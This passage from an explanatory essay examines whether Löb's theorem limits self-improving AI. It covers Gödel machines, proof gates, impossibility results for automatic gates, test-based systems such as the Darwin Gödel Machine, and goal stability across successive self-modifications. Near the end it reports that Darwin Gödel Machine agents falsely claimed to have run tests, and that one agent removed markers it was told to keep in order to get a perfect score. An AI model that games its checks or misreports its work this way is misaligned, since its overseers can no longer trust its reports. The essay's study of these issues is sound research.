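Now suppose each successor searches for proofs 10 percent faster than its parent. The last agent is then 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰ times as fast as the first, or about 2.5 × 10⁴¹ times. It is much better at proving any theorem that still has a proof of reasonable length in PA.

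The calculation assumes that each successor can improve on its parent by another 10 percent, but physical limits on computing would probably stop this well before the thousandth handover. It also assumes that PA+1000 is sound and that each parent can prove its successor's code follows the rule of acting only on checked proofs. Designers who wanted a million handovers could start with PA+1,000,000, since a short program can generate the axioms of either theory.

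Raw speed is also a crude measure of capability. If an agent searches for proofs by listing every string in a 100-symbol alphabet, each extra symbol multiplies the work by 100. Being 2.5 × 10⁴¹ times faster would let it find proofs only about 20 symbols longer in the same time. A better way of choosing which proofs to try could help far more, and the suggester can adopt one. The example therefore shows that a successor with weaker axioms can be enormously faster, but how much capability that speed adds depends on how it searches.

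### Using a faster prover without trusting it

An agent cannot prove that a machine with the same axioms is sound, but it can still benefit from that machine by checking its work. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine M that may perform a certain action once it has verified a sentence A. To work faster, M builds an assistant, M′, that looks for proofs in the same theory and alerts M when it has proved A. M can establish that M′ reasons correctly in that theory. But the alert shows M only that A is provable, and by Löb's theorem M cannot in general infer A from that. M has to get the proof from M′ and check it line by line, even though it can predict that it will find no mistake.

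Weaver presents this as a paradox, because the check seems pointless. But it may reduce M's capability only slightly. Pudlak notes that in every reasonable formal system, a computer can check a proof in time that grows at most as a fixed power of the proof's length. Finding a proof has no comparable time limit, because no computable function of a sentence's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. Suppose M′ uses a warehouse full of processors for a month to find a proof of ten million lines. If M checks a million lines a second, it can check the proof and accept the result in ten seconds.

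This weakens the argument that a parent without a general soundness proof would have to do all its successor's reasoning itself. M has to repeat every step of the finished proof, but it avoids the month of failed attempts and doesn't have to predict what M′ will find. It can also replace M′ with a faster prover any number of times. But M has to stay in place and check each result before anyone acts on it, so it can never leave M′ to act alone. M becomes the bottleneck when decisions have to be quick or proofs are very long.

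Weaver also describes a case in which checking is impossible. M might easily prove that a proof of A exists, and even have a program that would write it out, but the proof could be astronomically long. M then cannot act on A. The speed-up theorem suggests how such cases arise. A theory with the soundness schema for M's theory could go from "A is provable" to A in one step, whereas M has to produce the whole proof.

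A cleverer way of checking proofs does not remove this difficulty. Pudlak describes a proof format that lets a verifier test a proof of any length by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits. But passing this test shows only that a correct proof very probably exists. M needs a conclusion about A, which it could not draw even if it were certain that a proof exists.

M's designers could program it to act whenever it proves that A is provable, which solves both of these cases. Weaver shows that this rule doesn't cover every case. For instance, an action might require a safety condition to hold for every number n, and M might prove that the condition is provable for every n without being able to prove that it is true for every n. Weaver proposes replacing truth with a weaker notion, "assertible", as the standard for action.

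### Compilers and chips

Many improvements to a machine change one component, such as the compiler, which translates the machine's source code into instructions for the processor. A parent may want to prove that the translated version of every program behaves as its source code specifies. This statement covers infinitely many programs, but it doesn't mention provability. The parent can prove it by showing that the compiler translates each basic instruction correctly, and that if it translates two pieces correctly, it also translates their combination correctly. Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved a theorem of this general kind for CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, and had a computer check the proof.

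The same goes for a chip that adds two 32-bit numbers. The parent describes the circuit in its theory and proves that for every pair of inputs, the output is their sum, with any overflow discarded. Löb's theorem does not interfere, because the parent never has to infer that a sentence is true from the fact that some theory proves it. The proof covers only the circuit's design, so the parent still needs tests or other evidence that the factory built the chip correctly.

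Even a proof checker is an ordinary component in this sense. PA can prove that a certain program accepts exactly the valid PA proofs, but it can't prove that everything those proofs establish is true.

A parent can also prove that a new component gives the same outputs as the old one in less time, so the improved machine will accept the same proofs sooner. This proof justifies only as much confidence in the new machine as the parent had in the old one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's naturalistic principle requires an agent to justify even its own continued operation by proof. Under that principle, the parent had no general proof that the old machine was sound, so proving the two equivalent does not give it one for the new machine. But an engineer who already accepts the old machine can install the faster component based on the equivalence proof alone.

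## Would a machine that rewrites itself only on proof get stuck?

A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for proofs. No engineer approves its rewrites, but the machine must first prove that each one will raise its expected utility, a measure of how well it will do at its goal. In the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber says the design formalizes, in a certain sense, Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. If Löb's theorem limits capability anywhere, it should do so here, because this machine can't rewrite itself without a proof.

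### How a Gödel machine works

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the design, in which two programs run side by side. One acts in the world and can start out as any existing learning algorithm. The other looks for proofs that a rewrite would help. Bas Steunebrink, who worked on an implementation in Schmidhuber's group, calls them Solver and Searcher in an interview by Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. A scheduler divides the processor's time between them, and the Searcher can rewrite the scheduler too.

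The searcher starts with axioms about several subjects, which Schmidhuber, in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, lists in detail:

- Hardware: how the machine's memory changes from one processor cycle to the next.
- Program: the machine's own initial code, including the searcher. This is not circular, since a program can contain instructions for printing itself.
- Environment: what the designers assume about how the world responds to the machine's actions.
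- Rewards and costs: what each event, action and computing step adds or subtracts.
- Utility: the quantity to maximize, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.
- Mathematics: the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability.

The machine can extend a proof in only three ways. It can add an axiom, apply a rule of logic to earlier lines, or record the contents of part of its memory as a theorem, which lets evidence from its sensors enter the proof. It therefore never has to check a finished proof for mistakes.

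The searcher is looking for a target theorem, which compares two futures. For a candidate rewrite w and a time t slightly in the future, the theorem states:

U(switch to w at time t) > U(keep the current program and go on searching at time t)

Here U is expected utility. Once the searcher proves such a theorem, the machine checks that t has not passed, waits until t, and hands control to w. The rewrite can then replace everything except a few values the hardware controls, such as the clock.

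The initial searcher looks for proofs by trying out short programs that write them, and it gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If the programming language has 10 instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of about 1 in 10²⁰. Even if that program needs only 20 steps to write its proof, the search can take tens of thousands of years at a billion steps a second. A Gödel machine would therefore gain a great deal from a better searcher.

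### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's main result is that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that making it is better than waiting for the searcher to find another. This follows because the target theorem compares the rewrite with continuing to search, and the value of continuing already includes every rewrite that the search would produce later.

Suppose a machine has 100 days left and earns 1 point a day. If it keeps searching, it will find a program on day 10 that earns 5 points a day, for a total of 10 + 450 = 460 points. A rewrite that earns 2 points a day but stops the search would earn only 200 points, so its target theorem is false. Another that also earns 2 points a day but leaves the search running would earn 20 + 450 = 470 points, so its target theorem is true, and the machine will switch if it can prove this.

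Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but in general the argument requires the target theorem to be true. If an axiom states that a chip adds correctly and the chip has a fault, the axioms can be consistent and still prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. The result also guarantees only that any rewrite the machine makes is a good one, so a machine that never finds a proof, and therefore never changes, satisfies it too.

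Schmidhuber concedes that, even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful. A realistic machine must also ignore improvements whose proofs it lacks the time or memory to find. Schmidhuber says this should not worry us, because if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "then humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt a program because it has passed tests, without proof that it will help, and later self-improving systems do the same.

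Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, object that a Gödel machine can replace its axioms only with theorems derivable from them, so it never gets beyond what its first axioms imply. This is a fair description of its mathematics, since a machine that starts with PA cannot adopt Con(PA) just because it looks plausible. But its knowledge of the world can grow, because its observations become theorems too.

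### Can it approve a better proof searcher?

Suppose a Gödel machine could replace its searcher with a faster one that uses the same axioms. Schmidhuber suggests that it might be easy to prove this change worthwhile, since doubling the speed of part of the searcher will surely save more time than the few moments the change takes. The natural argument, that the faster searcher will find useful rewrites sooner, assumes that the rewrites it finds will be useful. The machine can establish only that the new searcher will prove them useful. Like A1, it lacks the soundness schema for its own axioms, here restricted to target theorems.

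Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, reach this conclusion from a simpler model. Their agent takes a default action unless it has checked a proof that another action is at least as good. To approve a successor of the same design, the agent has to prove that the successor will never do worse than its own default, and the Löbian obstacle blocks the natural proof if both use the same theory. A Gödel machine works in nearly the same way, except that its default is to remain a Gödel machine. It could still approve successors with weaker theories, which Fallenstein and Soares consider undesirable.

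Fallenstein and Soares add a second difficulty. To prove that a rewrite is better than continuing with its old program, the machine has to show that continuing would not turn out even better. But if its theory were inconsistent, the machine might later happen to "prove" that it should adopt the best possible program. Because the machine cannot rule this out, they conclude that it cannot prove any action strictly better than its default.

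That conclusion is too strong for some tasks. Suppose a lever pays the highest possible reward on every cycle, and the current program is not pressing it. Even if keeping the current program eventually led to the best possible one, the machine would lose at least one cycle's reward first. It can therefore prove that switching to a program that presses the lever is strictly better, whether or not its theory is consistent. In a second paper titled *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber likewise notes that simple tasks can have short proofs of target theorems, while for other tasks no such proof exists. The lever proof works because the reward has a known maximum that the rewrite reaches at once, which an open-ended task such as scientific research lacks.

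The target theorem compares two programs, so the machine can avoid part of the first difficulty. It doesn't have to prove that later rewrites will be good if the old and new programs would make the same ones at the same times. Suppose a rewrite raises the solver's earnings from 1 point a day to 2 and doesn't affect the search until day 10, when both programs would make the same further change. The new program is 10 points ahead by then, and the two futures are identical from that day on, so any harm from the later change is the same in both.

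This cancellation fails when a rewrite affects which later rewrites the machine makes or their timing. A faster searcher finds some proofs sooner and, within a limited life, finds others that the old searcher would never have reached. If one of them led to a harmful rewrite, the faster machine would be worse off. Even a better solver can affect later rewrites, because each new candidate then has to beat a better program.

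In the second paper, Schmidhuber answers the worry that a later rewrite might be destructive. The machine makes its first change only if it can prove that the change is useful when all later changes are taken into account. If the axioms are sound, a proof of the target theorem would establish that the change is useful in this sense. But Schmidhuber does not show that the machine can find such a proof for a new searcher. Fallenstein and Soares show that the natural proof fails, which leaves open whether a less obvious one succeeds. They have identified a step missing from Schmidhuber's argument, but the dispute is not settled.

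### Leaving the searcher alone

A machine can also use proofs to improve without changing its searcher. Schmidhuber compares the Gödel machine with Hsearch, an earlier design by Marcus Hutter that solves precisely defined problems such as factoring a number. Its fixed searcher looks for programs that provably solve the problem for every input, along with proofs of how long they take. Hsearch spends most of the remaining time running the program with the shortest proven time limit for the current input.

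Hsearch accepts programs only on proof, but it needs to prove only ordinary facts about factoring programs and never has to approve another proof searcher. Löb's theorem therefore does not stop it from finding better programs. On large enough problems, it takes at most slightly longer (for example, 1 percent) than the fastest program that provably solves the problem.

The guarantee ignores a delay that is the same for every input but can be enormous. Schmidhuber says the constant slowdowns in such designs typically exceed a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make them useless in practice. The Gödel machine was meant to remove these delays by rewriting its own searcher. The Löbian obstacle therefore threatens its intended advantage over Hsearch. Its designers can still give it a good searcher at the start, but the machine may be unable to approve a better one by the obvious argument.

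### Attempts to build a proof gate

In 2013 a full Gödel machine was still under construction. Steunebrink told Muehlhauser about Sleight, a system in which a running program can inspect and change its own code. Sleight divides a computation into very small blocks and lets the program interrupt itself between any two of them, giving it about 50 million chances a second to do so on an ordinary desktop computer. Steunebrink considered this part solved. The remaining work was to describe Sleight's operation within a program that Sleight runs, so that the machine could reason about it. Steunebrink named Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle.

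Another problem was that automated provers usually assume that what they reason about doesn't change, but a Gödel machine's prover has to reason about running code that includes the prover itself. Steunebrink was also working on a different kind of self-growing system, and expected that people might have to test and correct such systems as they grew, much as they do with children.

A proof gate accepts a change only if it comes with a proof that a checker confirms. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working proof gate for changes to an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Each change must come with a proof, written for the proof checker Lean, that existing behaviour will stay the same. In one example, the gate accepts a new rule that treats a number placed before other numbers as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+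 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result.

The gate in Amin's system can itself change if the change passes another gate one level up. Amin also notes that language models can now propose changes along with their proofs. So a proof gate can let a system change its own rules, including some of the rules for accepting changes. Amin's gates require much less than a Gödel machine does, though. They require a proof that a change preserves old behaviour, but no proof that it raises utility or that a new reasoner is sound. They also rely on Lean's checker, which people trust without requiring the system to prove it sound.

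### A limit on every automatic gate

Moser and colleagues prove a more general limit than Löb's. It covers every automatic gate that always finishes, whether it checks proofs, runs tests or uses a review from another AI model.

They use a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current program outputs 0, so its score is 0. Now consider a candidate, q, that works as follows:

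1. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace the current program with q.
2. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1.

Such a program exists by Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own code, much as the diagonal lemma lets a sentence refer to itself. No gate can be right about its own version of q, because if the gate accepts q, q scores 0 and is not an improvement, and if the gate rejects q, q scores 1 and the gate has missed an improvement.

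Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result for gates that judge one candidate at a time is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, because scoring higher than a fixed current program is a property of a candidate's behaviour. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate.

They prove a second theorem, about an apparently easier task. A search program receives a list of candidate programs and has to return just one improvement, if the list contains any. It can even read the code that generates the list. But the first candidate can be a program that outputs 0 if the search returns it and 1 otherwise, and all the others can be copies of the current program. If the search returns the first candidate, that candidate outputs 0, so the search has returned a failure. If the search does anything else, the first candidate outputs 1, and the search has missed the only improvement.

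Random choices don't help. If a gate flips coins and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time, an ordinary program could always get the right answer by trying every possible sequence of flips and taking the majority result. The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a fixed program.

A third theorem shows how to restore the guarantee. If the gate considers only 100 candidates, limits the time spent generating each one, and runs each for at most a million steps, it can find an improvement whenever one of the 100 scores higher within those limits. The self-referential trick fails because a candidate using it would have to run the whole gate inside itself. That takes more than a million steps, so the candidate would time out and score 0.

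This guarantee covers only the time-limited score, which counts a program that outputs 1 after two million steps as a failure. Moser and colleagues show that a series of accepted updates can raise this score while the true score falls.

### What a proof gate misses

A proof gate that uses a sound theory never accepts a change that fails to improve the score, but it must miss infinitely many real improvements. Moser and colleagues explain why by asking which pairs of old and new programs a computer can list.

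A computer can list all the pairs that the gate would accept. It goes through every string of symbols and writes down a pair whenever the string is a valid proof that one program scores higher than another. No computer can list all the real improvements, because the old program may score 0 by running forever. If a complete list existed, we could find out whether any given program p ever outputs 1 by running p while watching the list. Either p would output 1, or the list would eventually show that a program that just prints 1 is an improvement on p. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules out such a method.

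The gate must therefore miss infinitely many improvements. If it missed only finitely many, we could add those pairs to its list and obtain the complete list, which is impossible.

The self-referential candidate q is an improvement that one proof gate misses but another could accept. Suppose the gate searches every proof in PA of up to a million symbols. If it found a proof that q outputs 1, it would accept q, and q would output 0. PA could prove this by following the calculation, so PA would be inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, the gate rejects q and q outputs 1. PA can prove this fact, but only in more than a million symbols. Adding Con(PA) as an axiom allows a short proof, as it did for the earlier sentence about a googolplex of symbols. A gate with a high enough limit would also accept q, but there would then be a new candidate that it would miss.

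### Why missing infinitely many improvements need not stop progress

A machine can miss infinitely many improvements and still reach the highest possible score. With the score that Moser and colleagues use, a machine whose current program outputs 0 can do this in a single change, by accepting a program that simply prints 1. PA can prove that this is an improvement, and no program can score higher. The gate still rejects its own version of q, but accepting q would not raise the score further, because q would also score only 1.

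Some scores have no maximum, such as the number of correct digits of π that a program prints before stopping. For every n, PA can prove by calculation that a program that prints n + 1 correct digits scores higher than one that prints n. A machine with enough memory could accept such changes forever while ignoring infinitely many other programs that would also have been better.

A proof gate can nevertheless get stuck. Under the earlier score, which rewards a program for outputting 1, the current program might search for a contradiction in PA and output 1 only if it finds one. If PA is consistent, this program runs forever and scores 0. A program that prints 1 would be better, but PA cannot prove that it is strictly better, because that would require proving that the search never succeeds. No other replacement has a provably higher score either, so the gate never accepts a change.

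A version of the target theorem in Schmidhuber's second paper solves this case, because it requires a proof only that a change will not make things worse. PA can prove that the program that prints 1 is at least as good as any other, so the machine can switch to it.

The weaker requirement doesn't solve every case. Suppose a machine with an unlimited life earns 1 point in total with its current program and would earn 2 with another, but only if the other program never switches itself off. If that program switches off only when it finds a contradiction in PA, a machine that uses PA cannot prove that changing is safe. It stays at 1 point forever if no third program earns more. If it also had Con(PA) as an axiom, it could prove that the other program never switches off, and it would change.

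This logical limit does restrict what the machine achieves, but it depends on the machine's axioms, its refusal to act without proof, and a reward based on what happens over unlimited time. If the reward required the program to stay on for only a thousand years, PA could prove by a finite calculation that it would. The machine might still get stuck because it didn't find a proof in time. That more ordinary failure is also more likely than the logical one for a searcher that needs tens of thousands of years to find a program of 20 instructions.

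## Does the obstacle touch self-improvement that does not rely on proof?

Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove, so it can block a change only where approval depends on a proof. A1 gets stuck because it has to infer that an action achieves the goal from the fact that A0's theory proves it does. A machine that tests its successor on a sample of tasks, and installs it if the results are good enough, never makes that inference.

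In the earlier puzzle, a correct pair of numbers earns $20 and a wrong pair costs $1000. The parent could test A0 on 150 practice puzzles whose answers the parent already knew. If A0 wrote a wrong pair 2 percent of the time, roughly the break-even rate, it would have less than a 5 percent chance of solving all 150. A perfect record is therefore good evidence that building A0 will pay, provided the practice puzzles resemble the real one. This holds even if A0 uses the same axioms as its parent or stronger ones, which the parent cannot prove sound, because the evidence comes from A0's test results.

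### Would the same limit apply to people?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote in their 2013 paper that they did not think the Löbian obstacle would block AI. They argued that if it did limit what machines could achieve, it would limit humans equally.

The argument has force because Löb's theorem assumes so little about the reasoner. Nobody has proved that human reasoning is sound, yet people have improved their methods for centuries. They adopted written numerals, statistics and computers because these worked. This shows only that any limit lies above what people have achieved so far. But engineers build AI systems with methods that a machine could copy, such as trying a change and measuring the result. If a theorem ruled out a machine building a better reasoner this way, but did not rule out people doing so, it would have to depend on some difference between people and the machine.

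The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem that no machine can match a human mathematician. Even if they were right, that would not show that the Löbian obstacle limits how capable a self-improving AI can become. An ordinary script, with no special mathematical insight, can run two programs on the same tasks and keep the better one.

The comparison with people supports the view that improvement without proof is possible, but it doesn't show how long such improvement can safely continue. People have mostly improved their tools and habits, which they can give up if they turn out badly, and no one has rewritten their own brain. The risk of a fatal error accumulates with each change, so a computer emulation of a brain that edited itself a billion times would need a risk well below one in a billion per edit to be likely to survive. Nothing in human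 experience suggests that ordinary judgement is that reliable.

### An agent that rewrites its own tools

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-improving system that replaces the original Gödel machine's proofs with tests. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system will help. For instance, a new testing tool may help an agent built on one language model but confuse an agent built on another.

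The system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. It keeps an archive of agents and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be picked, and agents that already have many working offspring are less likely, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies logs of its own performance, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code.
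3. The resulting agent attempts a set of coding tasks and receives a score.
4. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

An agent can therefore enter the archive with a lower score than its parent. Scores matter mainly when the system picks the next parent. This tolerance proved useful, because two ancestors of the best agent on one benchmark had scored below their own parents.

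After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, which requires repairs to real software projects. The first agent had solved 20.0 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. When Zhang and colleagues had the first agent write all the changes, the gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the later agents were better at making improvements as well as at solving the tasks.

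Choosing the best of many agents on the same tasks can exaggerate progress, so the results on new tasks and models matter more. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, although it was not selected using Polyglot. With a newer language model, the first agent solved 19.0 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent.

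No one proved that any of these agents reasoned soundly. But the experiment tested only some of the changes a self-improving system might make. The language model stayed fixed, as did the rules for running the archive and picking parents. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model for later work because it takes so much computing power. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks even without retraining.

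The method also assumes that an agent with a higher coding score will be better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which describes a related system, reports that this assumption can fail. That system judges an agent by the scores of its descendants. Under certain assumptions, a search with access to the true value of this measure could behave like a Gödel machine. The Huxley-Gödel machine uses tests to estimate how useful a change will be once later changes are taken into account, whereas Schmidhuber's machine has to prove it.

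### Limiting the total risk of a mistake

A system that runs enough tests will eventually accept a useless change by luck. If each of 100 useless changes independently has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is more than 99 percent.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a limit on the risk across the whole series of tests. The designers choose a total, such as 5 percent, and divide it among the tests. For example, they can give test number k a share of 5/(k(k + 1)) percent, which is 2.5 percent for the first test, about 0.83 percent for the second and about 0.42 percent for the third. These shares never add up to more than 5 percent, however many tests there are. The system installs a change only if the chance that a useless change would do so well on fresh data is no more than that test's share. If the tests are statistically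 valid, the chance of ever installing a change that fails to raise the expected score is at most 5 percent.

Wu and colleagues tested this on a program that calculates integrals. Each change altered how finely the program divided the area it was measuring, and the score was the share of 36 problems solved to a required accuracy. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds. When the system accepted any change that did better on eight sampled problems, it wrongly accepted at least one change in 76.5 percent of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine wrongly accepted none, and its final score averaged 77.66 percent, compared with 75.82 percent for the simpler rule, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons.

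This result supports careful testing more than a limit on total risk. A system that applied a 5 percent limit to each test also wrongly accepted nothing, and needed slightly fewer comparisons. With a stricter accuracy requirement, even the system that relied on eight problems made no mistakes.

The total limit made more difference in simulations with artificial changes. It cut the share of runs with a wrong acceptance from between 3 and 4 percent to 0.2 percent or less, but nearly all the mistakes it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect, so preventing them gained little. The extra caution also made the system miss more real improvements, which can leave it less capable. In one setting where improvements were small, it accepted an average of 0.32 per run, compared with 1.30 under the separate 5 percent limits.

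Wu and colleagues also tested the method on a program that learns to classify images. In each round, they trained copies of the current program at different learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the program. The system accepted a lower rate in the first round, and accuracy on images set aside for a final check rose from 65.36 to 77.35 percent. Training for the same time at the old rate reached only 68.76 percent, so most of the gain came from the change. In the second round, the best candidate looked 0.43 percentage points better during development but showed no gain in 25,000 fresh comparisons, and the system rejected it. One run with two decisions shows that the procedure can work on a real learning program, but not how often it would make mistakes over many decisions.

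A system with a limit on total risk can also stop improving for purely statistical reasons. Suppose each test consists of ten comparisons, and a candidate no better than the current program has an even chance of winning each one. It then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning all ten. By the seventh test, the permitted risk is lower than that, so the system must reject even a candidate that wins every comparison. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if there is a fixed limit on how strong the evidence from any one test can be, a system that divides its risk in this way will, with probability 1, accept only finitely many changes.

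Larger tests can avoid this problem. At the thousandth test, a candidate that won 25 comparisons out of 25 would still pass. Real candidates rarely win every time and would need many more comparisons, so the practical limit is how much evidence can be collected.

The guarantee also depends on a protected part of the system that candidates cannot change. It contains the tests, controls access to fresh data and records how much risk the system has used. Any change to it needs a separate justification. The Statistical Gödel Machine is therefore less ambitious than Schmidhuber's design, which was meant to rewrite its own proof searcher as well.

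### AI systems that help build their successors

AI companies already use their models to help build better ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examines how much this speeds up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes METR's conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). According to this summary, capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check these figures because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also reports considerable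 uncertainty about how to interpret that evidence.

In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than AI improving itself without human help.

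These reports don't settle how much AI accelerates research, but the strong claim would be doubtful even if there were no acceleration. Models have helped people build more capable successors without anyone proving those successors sound. No such proof was possible, because language models sometimes make false statements. If improvement required a proof of soundness, none of this progress would have happened.

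This evidence concerns people and AI working together, since people still decide which models to build and release, and they design many of the tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A system that cannot design good tests for its successors still depends on people to judge those successors, but this is a gap in skill that later models may close.

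Slow or missing feedback may limit how fast a system improves, including in areas where no one would attempt a formal proof. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, observe that AI-assisted discovery has advanced fastest in areas such as code and mathematics, where checking is easy and automatic. A new drug, by contrast, may need years of trials before anyone knows whether it works. Cao and Yang see a deeper problem with new concepts such as entropy, whose value became clear only through later theories and technologies. A system that kept only what raised its current score could discard such an idea.

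### When the tested score rises and the true score falls

A self-improving system that relies on tests has no assurance that each change it accepts is an improvement. Moser and colleagues prove impossibility theorems that apply whether a system accepts changes by test or by proof, and they give an example in which every accepted update makes a program worse.

Suppose a program faces ten tasks, and the test counts only correct answers that arrive within a time limit. The true score counts every correct answer, however long it takes. The first version gets all ten tasks right but always misses the time limit, so its tested score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the program answer one more task quickly and another task wrongly:

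| Version | Correct and fast | Correct but slow | Wrong | Tested score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After update 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| After update 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates because each one raises the tested score by 1, but the true score falls from 10 to 5 over the same updates. The gate cannot detect the loss because its test ends before the program would produce the slow answers it used to get right.

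Löb's theorem does not cause this loss. The programs don't refer to themselves, and the gate doesn't need to check whether a theory is sound. PA can prove that every update lowers the true score, because each version finishes and its run can be traced step by step. A gate that used a sound theory and required a proof of a higher true score would have rejected all five updates.

The final version is less capable than the original by the true score, since it fails five tasks that the original could complete. If one of the lost tasks was to check commands for danger, the final version is also less safe. But a user who needed every answer within the time limit would be right to prefer it. The updates do damage only if the user cares about correct answers that the test doesn't count.

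A limit on the total risk of wrong acceptances would not prevent this, because every update does raise the tested score, and a Statistical Gödel Machine using this test would check only that. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot fix a badly chosen objective.

An agent's score also diverged from the researchers' goal in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Sakana AI, one of the organizations behind the system, reports on its web page *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that agents sometimes claimed to have run software tests when they had not. The researchers asked the system to fix this and scored its attempts with a program that checked the agents' output for certain markers. Some attempts helped, but one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which it had been told to leave alone. The researchers caught this because the archive recorded every change.

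An archive can also limit the damage from gradual losses. If a longer test later showed that the original program solved ten tasks and the latest only five, the developers could go back to the original. Moser and colleagues recommend evaluating routine updates with a short time limit and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. They leave open how quickly losses can build up between the longer tests if the system proposing updates learns when those tests are.

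## Could a careful agent decline to improve because it cannot trust its successor?

An agent that can improve itself by trial and error might still choose not to. It may want its successors to keep its present goals, and know that a change can pass every test and still alter those goals later. A cautious agent would then refuse any change it was unsure about. If it needed a proof to be sure enough, and Löb's theorem ruled out that proof, the theorem would limit how capable the agent could become.

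### How sure would the agent have to be?

Benja Fallenstein, who studied the obstacle at MIRI's research workshops, argues for a very strict standard in the MIRI interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013). Fallenstein asks what it would take for an AI's goals to survive if it rewrote itself billions of times. If each change has an independent risk p of ruining the goals, they survive n changes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 99 percent chance of survival, p can be at most about 0.01/n.

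| Number of changes | Highest acceptable risk per change | Trials without failure needed to show this |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion |

The last column uses a common statistical standard. If the true risk were above the limit in the middle column, the chance of that many trials without a failure would be under 5 percent.

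Even 300 billion trials might not be enough, because they might not resemble the situation that matters. Fallenstein worries about a change made early on, whose effects have to remain good after the AI has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system. Nobody can simulate that without already having the resources of such an AI. The AI would need to reason abstractly about situations it cannot test, and the only way Fallenstein knows to become extremely confident in such reasoning is formal proof checked by a computer.

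This brings back the Löbian obstacle, because the first AI in the series cannot work through the design of the millionth. It needs a general argument that each AI approves only successors that reason correctly.

### Does it take a billion risky changes?

The argument depends heavily on the number of changes. Thirty changes that each doubled a machine's speed would make it a billion times faster, and the acceptable risk per change would be about 1 in 3,000. An AI might also make a billion changes, only a hundred of which affected its goals or the way it judges later changes. Most of the others might be like the faster sorting routine or the new compiler, which the Löbian obstacle does not affect.

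An agent can also choose changes that are easy to check. Suppose it wants to replace the program that controls a water tank's pumps. It divides the water levels into ten bands and lists, for each band, every band that the new program could lead to next. The list may include moves that never happen, as long as it leaves out none that do. If no sequence of moves on the list leads to an overflow, the new program cannot make the tank overflow. There are only ten bands, so a computer can check every possibility. Programmers use this kind of analysis on much more complicated software.

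The method works because the agent can describe in advance everything the pump program might do. A successor that invents new programs is harder to analyse, since the description would have to cover inventions its parent has not thought of. So an agent can make many safe improvements by direct analysis, but that doesn't answer Fallenstein's question about the millionth AI.

### Risks that do not simply add up

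The figures in the table assume that errors are independent. The interview quotes Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, suggesting that this assumption could be dropped by using a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. For example, the AI could have a safety margin between 0 and 1, where 0 means its goals are lost for good, and make a change only if the expected margin afterwards is at least as high as the margin before.

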